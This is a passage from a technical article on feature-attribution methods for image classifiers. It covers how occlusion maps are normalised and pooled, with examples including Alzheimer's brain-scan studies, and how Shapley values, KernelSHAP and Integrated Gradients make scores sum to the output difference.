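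The number of classes also affects comparisons between tasks. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) warn about this for tests that gradually destroy an image. In a two-class task, the probability tends towards 0.5 rather than 0, so the area under the probability curve is larger than in a task with many classes. The same limit affects occlusion. Removing all the evidence for a class may lower a probability of 0.9 by only about 0.4 in a two-class task, but by almost 0.9 in a task with 1,000 classes.

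Probabilities are better for questions about the classifier's confidence, such as whether hiding an object would take that confidence below a decision threshold. Logits are better for comparing evidence between a very confident prediction and an uncertain one. With more than two classes, log-odds are safer than a single class's logit, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the log-odds.

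### What normalisation removes

Researchers often rescale each map before displaying or evaluating it. Three common methods are

- dividing by the maximum: a_i / max(a),
- scaling to the range from 0 to 1: (a_i - min(a)) / (max(a) - min(a)),
- scaling to a fixed sum, such as 1: a_i / (a_1 + ... + a_n).

All three divide zero by zero in image B. With a real classifier, the scores in B would rarely be exactly zero, so the table also includes a version of B with small random variations.

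| Scores of patches 1 to 4 | Image A | Image C | Image B, exact | Image B, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.002, 0.001, -0.001, -0.001 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | undefined | 1, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5 |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | undefined | 1, 0.67, 0, 0 |
| Sum of 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | undefined | 2, 1, -1, -1 |

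Dividing every score in a map by the map's maximum, when that maximum is positive, preserves the signs and ratios of the scores but removes their absolute size. A map whose highest score was 0.002 then looks as bright as one whose highest score was 0.9.

Scaling scores to the range from 0 to 1 also removes the zero point. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in one image become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 0.3, 0.1 and -0.1 in another. The last patch supports the class in the first image and counts against it in the second, but the normalised maps are identical.

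Scaling to a fixed sum makes every score depend on all the others. It also becomes unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because the divisor is then close to zero. This is why a drop of 0.002 in the noisy version of B turns into a score of 2.

The division by zero can occur in practice. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) gives the formula for scaling scores to the range from 0 to 1 on the condition that the maximum and minimum differ. Klein and colleagues found that storing maps at lower numerical precision rounded some of them to all zeros, which made some evaluation scores infinite or undefined. A study that drops such maps without reporting it would leave out the images on which the method found nothing.

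### How recent studies normalise maps

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks. To compare where the methods place importance, regardless of units, they took the absolute value of every score and scaled each map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing averages over 1,000 images. The sizes of the raw scores would interfere with that comparison, but taking absolute values also makes a patch that lowers the output by 0.3 when hidden look the same as one that raises it by 0.3.

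The rescaling can also change where the importance appears to lie. Nishankar and colleagues report the fraction of each map's total that falls on the object for their gradient-based methods and for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's internal features. Suppose the object's patch scores 0.5 and three background patches score 0.3 each. The object has 36% of the total before rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, and 100% afterwards.

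They evaluated occlusion by checking whether the highest score lies inside a box around the object. This test doesn't have the same problem, because once the scores are absolute values, rescaling cannot change the position of the highest one. Occlusion passed on 66% to 96% of images, depending on the network, compared with an expected 59% for a random point. However, the test counts every image equally, including images like B, where noise determines the position of the highest score.

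Other studies discard the negative scores. Klein and colleagues did so because some of their methods produce only positive scores. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares maps with records of where people look, and those records also have no negative values. The paper converts each map into a probability distribution and warns that "this conversion is not a formality" because it determines which properties of the explanation remain.

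Even scores that start with the correct total can lose it this way. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) starts with attributions that sum to a model's similarity score for a sentence and an image. It then sets the negative ones to zero, scales the rest to a sum of 1 and adds them up for each object. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and -0.3, which sum to 0.9, become shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Scores of 0.08, 0.04 and 0, which sum to only 0.12, become the same shares. These shares suit comparison with the proportion of time people spend looking at each object, but they cannot show whether the sentence matched one image better than another.

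*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) divides each map by its 99th percentile to make maps "more comparable across methods and subjects". This is less sensitive to a single extreme value than dividing by the maximum. But if the non-zero scores cover less than 1% of the image, the 99th percentile is zero. The study also removes all scores below a percentile threshold. For brain scans it uses the 99th percentile, which gave the best evaluation results in nearly all cases. Each map then highlights about 1% of the scan, whether the network relied on a small area or a large one.

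Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why dividing by the maximum can add variance to comparisons. The maximum depends on a single extreme value, and for random values from a normal distribution it keeps growing as the number of values increases. This argument is weaker for occlusion scores measured in probability, which can't exceed 1. Still, one unusual patch can change the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues point out that a scale that makes a map easy to view need not be suitable for measuring differences between maps. They divide by the root mean square instead:

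a_i / sqrt((a_1² + a_2² + ... + a_n²) / n).

They chose this over the standard deviation, which measures distances from the map's average, because zero means "no contribution" while the average has no particular meaning. The method preserves signs and the zero point, but not the size of the effect. Patch 1 scores 2 in image A and 1.15 in image C, although hiding it has the same effect in both. In the noisy version of B, patch 1 scores 1.51, more than any patch in C.

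### Rescaling to the correct sum

If the scores have the wrong total, multiplying them all by the same factor can correct it:

new a_i = a_i · (f(x) - f(b)) / (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n).

Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) that this makes almost any map complete without making it a better explanation. Even a flat map, which gives every pixel the same score, can be complete. For images A, B and C, it would give each of the four patches a score of 0.225. The scores would sum to 0.9 in every image but would not show which patches mattered.

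Rescaling an occlusion map also makes the individual scores harder to interpret. The scores in image A stay the same, while those of the three important patches in image C fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The new scores happen to equal the patches' Shapley values, but hiding any one of these patches still lowers the output by 0.9. Before rescaling, patch 1 correctly had the same score in both images. Afterwards, its score in A is three times its score in C, although hiding it has the same effect in both.

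In image B, rescaling is either impossible or harmful. The noisy scores become 1.8, 0.9, -0.9 and -0.9, even though no removal changed the output by more than 0.002. Rescaling can also reverse the signs of scores whose sum is negative. With an output difference of 0.9, scores of 0.1 and -0.3 become -0.45 and 1.35, so the patch that supported the class now seems to count against it, and vice versa.

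### Pooling brain scans

Medical studies often combine maps from many patients. Researchers can align brain scans so that each position corresponds to the same part of the brain in everyone, which makes averaging by location more meaningful than for ordinary photographs.

Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy older people. They covered either a cube 40 voxels wide (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel) or an entire brain area from a standard atlas, and the score was the drop in the probability of the class they were explaining. They averaged the maps over test scans from 30 patients and 30 healthy controls, then divided the sum of the scores in each area by the sum for the whole brain.

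The middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain, received the largest share:

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cube occlusion | 12.1% | 6.2% |
| Whole-area occlusion | 29.7% | 20.4% |

These results support the conclusion that the network depended strongly on this area, especially as the area also ranked first or second with two gradient-based methods. They do not show that the area supplied 29.7% of the evidence for Alzheimer's disease, because the other form of occlusion gave it less than half that share for the same network and patients. Rieke and colleagues note that whole-area occlusion covers only one area at a time, which produced very high scores for the temporal lobe and hardly any for the rest of the brain.

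The size of an area may also affect its share. If every voxel receives the full drop from hiding its area, the sum over the area is the drop multiplied by the number of voxels. If hiding either of two areas lowered the probability by 0.1, but one area were three times as large, their shares would be 75% and 25%. The hippocampus is much smaller than the middle temporal gyrus, so it would get a smaller share even if hiding it had the same effect. Reporting the average drop for each area would avoid this problem.

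Comparing patients with controls needs particular care because their scores measure drops in different probabilities. Scores for patients measure the drop in the probability of Alzheimer's disease, and scores for controls the drop in the probability of being healthy. With two classes, one probability rises when the other falls. If covering an area makes any brain look more diseased and raises the probability of Alzheimer's disease by 0.05, this effect subtracts 0.05 from the area's score in patients and adds 0.05 in controls. Rieke and colleagues suspected that the network might confuse the covered cube with shrunken brain tissue. Some differences between the two groups could therefore come from the fill.

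Averages can also hide differences between patients. Rieke and colleagues found that the temporal lobe mattered most for some patients, while the cortex was crucial for others. If half the patients have scores of 0.4 and 0 for two areas and the other half have 0 and 0.4, both areas average 0.2, although no patient has that pattern. The total also can't be used to measure severity. Alzheimer's damage spreads through the brain as the disease progresses, so an advanced case may resemble image B, with several damaged areas that are each enough for the diagnosis. Its total could be lower than that of a milder case with only one damaged area.

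*Understanding 3D CNN Behavior for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis from Brain PET Scan* (Islam and Zhang, 2019) took a similar approach with PET scans, comparing the shares from five methods, averaged over scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Cube occlusion gave the largest share to the postcentral gyrus (8.8%), whole-area occlusion to the precuneus (14.1%) and layer-wise relevance propagation to the cerebral white matter (32.6%). White matter fills much of the brain, so its share isn't comparable with that of a single fold such as the postcentral gyrus.

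Islam and Zhang concluded that the network focuses on the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, but their published rankings do not support this well. The hippocampus appears in none of the five lists of the top five areas, and the list for layer-wise relevance propagation contains no part of the temporal lobe. The occlusion results show that hiding parts of the temporal lobe affected the output, but not that the network relied mainly on them.

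Regional sums can be compared with an outside measurement without treating the sums as shares. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) adds up the relevance scores in each participant's hippocampus and correlates the sums with its volume. A strong correlation would show that the scores follow a known sign of Alzheimer's disease. But if scores increase everywhere when the network is more confident of the disease, the hippocampus sum would correlate with volume even if the network ignored the hippocampus's size. The study also calculates the total relevance in each scan, which can be used to check for this. In a separate occlusion test, it halves the brightness inside a cube to imitate the loss of grey matter. This makes comparisons between patients clearer, because each score estimates how the network would respond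 to a similar loss in the same place.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scales Grad-CAM maps to a fixed sum for each image before analysing regions, including 95 brain areas. This prevents images with high totals from dominating the results. But with occlusion maps, the same scaling would give the noise in image B as much weight as the drop of 0.9 in image A.

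### Pooling scores that add up

Lelièvre and Chen developed a way to summarise a whole dataset so that regional sums are valid. Their summary explains the correlation between a model's predictions and the true values. If g_ij is the attribution of input j for example i, y_i is the true value and μ is the average true value, the summary score of input j is

h_j = average over i of g_ij · (y_i - μ) / (σ_f · σ_y),

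where σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. Completeness guarantees that the attributions for each example sum to its prediction minus a constant, the average output for the baselines. The constant has no effect on the correlation, so the summary scores sum exactly to it. For the network that predicts a picture's contrast from brain scans, the correlation was 0.56, and Lelièvre and Chen could divide it among brain areas by simple addition. The first visual area, V1, contributed positively, and the next three contributed negatively.

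The same formula would not work exactly with occlusion scores, because each example has its own completeness gap. Any correlation between the gaps and the true values would be left over and could not be assigned to any region. Lelièvre and Chen's method also requires the information to stay in the same place across the dataset, so they consider it unsuitable for recognising cats in photographs, where a cat can appear anywhere.

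Pooled scores can be useful even if they do not measure shares of evidence. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, trained a separate classifier for each image generator to distinguish its pictures from real ones. They calculated Integrated Gradients for these classifiers, took the median absolute score in each image and averaged these medians over many images. They combined this average with the classifier's accuracy to measure how realistic the generator's pictures are. The measure's correlation with how often people misjudged whether a picture was real ranged from -0.69 to -0.96 across four datasets, each with 7 to 13 generators.

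This supports using the combined measure to predict human judgements, but it does not show that a generator with higher saliency scores produces images with more evidence of being fake, because absolute values and medians do not preserve completeness and each generator has its own classifier. The sizes of the scores also depend on the network design, so Ristori and colleagues multiply them by 10 for one design and by 0.1 for another to bring them into a similar range. They use only one design within each dataset, so the comparisons between generators do not depend on this adjustment.

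### What a study should report

For each image, a study should report f(x), f(b) and the sum of the original scores. The sum is needed because images A, B and C all have an output difference of 0.9, but their scores sum to 0.9, 0 and 2.7. The study should also report the output scale, the class, the fill, and the size and spacing of the patches. It should sum the patch scores before combining overlapping patches or copying scores to individual pixels, because both steps can inflate the sum.

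Researchers who normalise their maps should also make the originals available. They should give the formula, explain how they treated negative scores and report how many maps had no usable divisor. If they compare groups, they should also show how the scores vary within each group and give the size of each region, so that readers can tell whether a few images or a large region produced the result.

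Researchers need to test a claim about a region directly, by hiding the whole region at once. This takes one additional model run per region and image.

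## How do Shapley values and Integrated Gradients make scores add up?

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both track the output as the input changes from the baseline to the full image, and credit each change in output to the features that changed. The output starts at f(b) and ends at f(x), so the credits sum to f(x) − f(b). Shapley values add one feature at a time and average each feature's credit over every possible order. Integrated Gradients changes all the features together along a straight line. Occlusion measures each change separately, starting from the full image, so its scores need not sum to this difference.

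### Averaging over orders

Suppose we reveal the features of an image one at a time, and let P_i be the set of features already visible when we reveal feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect over all n! orders:

a_i = (1 / n!) · (sum over all orders of [u(P_i ∪ {i}) - u(P_i)]).

Many orders put the same set S in front of feature i. Grouping them gives the more common form of the formula:

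a_i = sum over all S that do not contain i of (|S|! · (n - |S| - 1)! / n!) · [u(S ∪ {i}) - u(S)].

As Sarpong and Commey explain, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

To see why the values sum correctly, take the order 1, 2, ..., n and add up the effects:

[u({1}) - u(∅)] + [u({1, 2}) - u({1})] + ... + [u(D) - u(D \ {n})] = u(D) - u(∅).

Every intermediate output cancels, which leaves f(x) - f(b). The same happens in every other order, so the averages also sum to f(x) - f(b). In the study-room model, f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the six orders give these effects:

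| Order | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book, desk, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| book, lamp, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| desk, book, lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| lamp, book, desk | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| desk, lamp, book | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| lamp, desk, book | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

The interaction among the three objects is worth 2, and it appears only when the last of them arrives. Each object is last in a third of the orders, so each receives ⅔. Deng and colleagues prove the general rule in their Theorem 9:

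a_i = sum of J(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain i.

Shapley values split each interaction equally among its members, so the total counts it once. Occlusion uses only the orders in which the feature being scored comes last, which gives 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and lamp. These effects come from different rows of the table, so they need not sum to 5.

The equal split follows from completeness and three further requirements: a feature that never affects the output scores zero, interchangeable features score the same, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Completeness alone is not enough, because any single row of the table is complete, including the first, which gives the desk nothing. Consider a model that outputs 1 if all the features in a set T are visible and 0 otherwise. Features outside T must score zero, and those inside must share the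 1 equally, so each gets 1/|T|. Any model's output on masked images is the constant f(b) plus a weighted sum of such AND models, with the interactions J(T) as the weights, so its scores are the same weighted sum of the AND models' scores.

The three example images from the previous section, which all have an output difference of 0.9, have these Shapley values:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
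| Patch 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of occlusion scores | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |

In image B, whichever of the two sufficient patches is added first raises the output by 0.9, and the other adds nothing. In image C, the output rises by the full 0.9 only when the last of the three necessary patches is added. Averaging over the orders divides the credit equally among these patches in each image.

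### Regression with a fixed sum

KernelSHAP obtains the same values from a regression on masked images. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from LIME and replaced its distance-based weights with a fixed formula. A mask that leaves s of n features visible has the weight

π = (n - 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n - s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of masks with s visible features. With ten features, a mask that shows only one of them has 70 times the weight of a mask that shows five.

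For the fully hidden image and the full image, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The linear model therefore has to match the classifier exactly on both. Its constant must equal f(b), and its coefficients must satisfy

w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n = f(x) - f(b).

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) writes this equation as an explicit constraint on the regression. A method that only runs the classifier on masked images can therefore be complete, and imposing the correct sum requires only two of those runs.

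The study room example isolates the effect of the constraint. With three features, all six partly hidden versions of the room have the same weight, so the only difference between KernelSHAP and the equally weighted LIME fit described earlier is that KernelSHAP must match the outputs for the full and empty rooms. The LIME fit gave scores of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 0.5 less than the output difference. The constraint raises each score by a sixth, to 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which are the Shapley values.

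### The cost of sampling and superpixels

Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires the model's output for all 2^n masks. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which takes more than a million runs. KernelSHAP therefore samples masks but still constrains the scores to sum correctly. Because this constraint holds however few masks it uses, a correct sum is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

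The formula for Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP is equivalent to estimating the scores without requiring them to add up, then dividing any gap between their sum and the required total equally among all the features. A background patch with no effect on the classifier therefore receives the same correction as a patch on the object.

To measure the remaining error, Covert and Lee explained one prediction of a model trained on census income data 250 times. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs. The original KernelSHAP had almost no systematic bias and varied less than the unbiased version, so they recommend it in practice. For the unbiased version, they proved that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks, so halving the typical error takes four times as many masks. They also found that pairing each mask with its opposite, which shows exactly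 the features the first one hides, reduces the variation.

One can also estimate Shapley values by sampling feature orders instead of masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two approaches on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other only 3 of 100, and finds regression on sampled masks much more accurate. If all the features share the same sampled orders, the scores sum exactly, because the effects within each order do. But the older sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe estimates each feature's score separately, so the intermediate model outputs need not cancel and the total is only approximately correct.

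Neither approach is practical for individual pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features even if each pixel is a single feature, and that one ordering of those features takes 10,000 model runs. Researchers therefore usually treat superpixels as the features. The superpixel scores sum to the output difference, but a superpixel's score generally differs from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. Suppose an interaction involves one pixel in one superpixel and three in another. The two regions receive a quarter and three quarters of it when pixels are the features, but half each when superpixels are. Dividing the image differently can therefore move credit between regions without changing the total.

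### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids masks and orders. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, so that at a fraction α of the way every pixel has completed the same fraction α of its change. The score of pixel i is

a_i = (x_i - b_i) · (integral from α = 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i at the point b + α(x - b)),

or the pixel's total change times its average gradient along the line.

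The proof of completeness uses the chain rule. Let g(α) be the output at b + α(x - b). As α increases, each pixel changes at the constant rate x_i - b_i, so the output changes at the rate

g'(α) = sum over all pixels i of (x_i - b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(b). Integrating each term on the right gives that pixel's score, so the scores sum to the output difference. Sundararajan and colleagues require the output to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which allows the kinks that many networks contain.

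Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1) to show how the scores depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The gradient for x1 equals x2, which is α, and averages ½ along the line. The same holds for x2, so both features score ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only x2 changes along the line. Feature x1 scores 0 because x1 - b1 = 0, and x2 scores 1 because its gradient equals x1, which is 1 throughout.

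| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output difference | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| Occlusion scores | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both baselines have an output of 0, so the scores add up to 1 either way, and you can't tell from the total that the credit has moved from one feature to the other. Using the baseline (1, 0) is a simpler case of using a black baseline for the black cat. A feature that already has its baseline value scores zero, and other features receive the credit for anything it does jointly with them.

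Any smooth route from the baseline to the image gives complete scores, because their sum depends only on the two endpoints, but the individual scores depend on the route. Revealing features one by one follows a route along the edges of a box instead of through its middle, and Shapley values average over all such routes. The two methods agree on x1·x2 but not in general. For f = x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, whereas Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓. Deng and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients divides each such product among its features in proportion to their exponents.

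Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, x1 and x2. They evaluate it at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Both sets of scores sum to 1, so both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

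### Numerical error

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the line. If it uses the end of each step, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, the scores for x1·x2 from (0, 0) sum to 1 + 1/m instead of 1. The sum is 2 with one step, which matches occlusion, but falls to 1.05 with 20 steps and about 1.003 with 300. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is wrong. This check is more useful for Integrated Gradients than for KernelSHAP, which forces the sum to be correct, but it can still miss errors in different pixels that cancel.

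Variants of the method can have larger errors. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the route to reflect known causal relations between features, such as one gene regulating another. Its scores are also complete in theory, but calculating them requires estimating how each feature changes along the route, which is known exactly in plain Integrated Gradients. With 100 steps on synthetic data, the completeness error was 0.14% to 0.20% of the output difference, compared with less than 0.00001% for plain Integrated Gradients. The comparison favors the plain method because the model was linear, so its gradients were constant.

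In a more realistic comparison, using a neural network trained on real gene data, the median error was 0.0675 for the causal variant and 0.0033 for plain Integrated Gradients, in units of the network's output. Michiels and colleagues consider errors of this size unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on how the scores rank the genes. An error of 0.0675 could matter more to someone comparing totals. In a separate test on synthetic data, doubling the number of steps roughly halved the causal variant's error. More steps can't reduce occlusion's completeness gap, because it comes from how the scores are defined, not how they are calculated. None of these tests used images, so the errors may differ in size for image classifiers.

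### Conserving a total from layer to layer

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards through the network and divide each unit's score among the units that feed into it. DeepLIFT starts with the output difference and divides it in proportion to how far each weighted input is from its value on the baseline. The proportions sum to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with f(x) and divides it in proportion to the weighted inputs themselves. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each unit's constant also receives a share, which is not passed on to the pixels. In the linear example f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 1, when both pixels equal 1, the output is 6, the pixels receive 2 and 3, and the constant receives the remaining 1.

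The scores from DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation depend on how the network performs its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that always give the same output but receive different scores from each of these methods. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same scores because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

### Why a total needs a baseline

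It would be simpler if the scores summed to f(x) itself, with no baseline to choose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that this requirement contradicts another one, which they call sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output must score zero. (This is a different property from Sensitivity-n.)

Scores cannot always sum to the model's output if pixels that don't affect it must score zero. For example, if a classifier returns 0.8 for every image, no pixel affects its output, so the scores sum to 0, not 0.8. They can instead sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and a baseline, which here is 0.8 - 0.8 = 0.

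A method that always distributes the whole output must therefore give nonzero scores to some pixels that don't affect the output. Sharing a model's constant equally among its inputs, as Bach and colleagues suggested for linear classifiers, has this effect. Scores can still sum to f(x) for a particular model and baseline, since the two requirements agree whenever f(b) is zero.

### Comparing complete totals

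If the baseline image and class are fixed, every total is measured relative to the same f(b), so totals differ by exactly as much as the outputs do. Averages also add up. Across images A, B and C, the average Shapley values of the four patches are 0.55, 0.25, 0.1 and 0, which sum to the average output difference of 0.9. A group of A and B images also has the same average total as a group of A and C images, which is not the case with occlusion.

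However, a complete total contains no information beyond the two outputs, f(x) and f(b), which can be computed with two runs of the classifier. A, B and C all have the same total, so it cannot show whether the evidence is concentrated in one patch, duplicated in two or dependent on three together. The method adds only the division of this total among the patches.

A blurred baseline moves the zero with each image. Blur Integrated Gradients, for example, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Suppose this is what happens with two photographs:

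| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the image | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Output for its blurred copy | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total of the scores | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The second photograph has twice the total, although the classifier is more confident about the first. Both totals are correct, but they measure what sharpening adds to the output, and the first photograph's large shapes already make the class fairly probable when it is blurred. Adding each photograph's f(b) to its total gives the classifier's output. The same problem arises with inpainting or any other baseline made from the image itself.

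The common zero can also be the model's average output over many inputs. Lundberg and Lee measure SHAP values, their version of Shapley values for explaining models, from the model's average prediction. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. Its totals are comparable across images if every image uses the same baselines, because each total is then f(x) minus the same average output.

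Even when the totals are correct, individual scores are harder to compare. Patch 1 has a lower Shapley value in image C than in image B, although hiding it lowers the output in C but not in B. The sum of the scores in a region can also differ from the effect of hiding that region. Patches 1 and 2 together have Shapley values of 0.9 in A, 0.9 in B and 0.6 in C, while hiding both lowers the output by 0.9 in every image. The sum is 0.3 too low in C because patch 3 receives that share of an interaction that disappears when patches 1 and 2 are hidden.

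## Does adding up make an explanation more faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Completeness makes scores more faithful as shares of the output because it fixes the total they must add up to. It doesn't guarantee that any single score is right, and it can obscure simple facts, such as how the output changes when one patch is removed.

### Counting each effect once

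The best argument for completeness is about bookkeeping. Deng and colleagues treat every explanation as a way of dividing a model's single-feature effects and interactions among the features, and they propose three principles for doing this faithfully:

- **Low approximation error.** The scores should cover nearly the whole output difference, not only the part that a linear approximation captures.
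- **No allocation to unrelated features.** An effect should go only to the features that produce it.
- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each effect should sum to that effect, so that it counts exactly once.

They checked fourteen methods against these principles:

| Principle violated | Methods |
|---|---|
| None | Shapley values, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, two versions of DeepLIFT |
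| Low approximation error | gradient times input, Grad-CAM, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation |
| No allocation to unrelated features | Deep Taylor, another version of layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Complete allocation | single-pixel occlusion, prediction difference analysis |
| Both allocation principles | patch occlusion |

Complete allocation is stricter than a correct total because it rules out errors that cancel each other. In the earlier model that adds an AND to an OR, the occlusion scores have the right total only because two errors cancel.

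However, the principle assumes that scores are shares of the output. In the study-room model, occlusion credits the full interaction of 2 to each of the book, the desk and the lamp, so the scores add up to 6 when there are only 2 units of output to divide. That total is an error if the scores are meant to be shares. But occlusion's score of 2 for the desk correctly measures how much the output falls when the desk is removed, which the Shapley value of ⅔ does not.

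Deng and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the three principles does not make a method ideal. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both meet them but split interactions differently. Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones.

They also compared the principles with two existing tests. One measures how well the scores predict the change in output when squares of the image are removed. Methods that meet all three principles usually had lower errors on this test, which was run on small networks trained on handwritten digits. But the test makes its predictions by adding up scores, so using it to support the principles is partly circular. The other test checks whether the highest scores fall inside a box around the object, and these methods did slightly better on it.

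### Sums that hide cancellation

Scores of 100 and -99 sum to 1, and so do scores of 0.5 and 0.5. If the output difference is 1, both pairs are complete, although they describe very different models.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* shows how scores that add up can still be misleading, using a network that separates two crescents of points on a plane. Away from the boundary between the crescents, the network's output is nearly constant, so points deep inside the same crescent should get similar scores. But for some of these points, the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline runs mostly through the steep region at the boundary. One coordinate then gets a large positive score and the other a large negative one, even though the two scores still add up to the correct total.

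The paper proposes a further condition, no-cancellation completeness:

|a_1| + |a_2| + ... + |a_n| = |f(x) - f(b)|.

If the scores are also complete, this means no two of them can have opposite signs. The paper's method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line with a curve that avoids steep regions where it can. The paper states a theorem that a path method meets the condition if and only if its path is a geodesic, which here means a path along which the output's total change is as small as possible.

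The absolute values of the scores don't always sum to the output difference. The model f = 4·x1 - 3·x2 from the first section has the same gradient everywhere, so with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1), every path gives scores of 4 and -3. Their absolute values sum to 7, but the output difference is 1.

The right scores are 4 and -3, because hiding the first pixel lowers the output by 4 and hiding the second raises it by 3. These scores fail the condition, yet the deliberately poor rule that Bach and colleagues used as a warning gives 4/7 and 3/7, which meet it. The condition therefore excludes real evidence against a class along with the artefacts. Weiss Haddad and colleagues give the example of a picture that joins a goldfinch to an indigo bunting. The bunting lowers the probability of "goldfinch", so a useful map should give it negative scores.

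The condition is more useful as a warning sign. If the absolute scores sum to far more than the output difference, one can hide the region with negative scores and check whether the output rises.

Avoiding steep regions may still help in practice. On 100 photographs, hiding the pixels ranked highest by Geodesic Integrated Gradients lowered the class probability more than hiding those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, with summary scores of 0.27 and 0.21, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. Geodesic Integrated Gradients took about 14 minutes per image instead of about a second. It also only approximates a geodesic, so the gain supports using a different path but provides little evidence about the condition itself.

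### What complete scores cannot reveal

Cancellation is one way for complete scores to mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a more general problem. Suppose a user wants to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the output. The table gives the outputs of three models that depend only on that pixel, whose value is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Each output changes linearly between the listed values.

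| Pixel value | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (image) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rising model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output of the flat model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output of the falling model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

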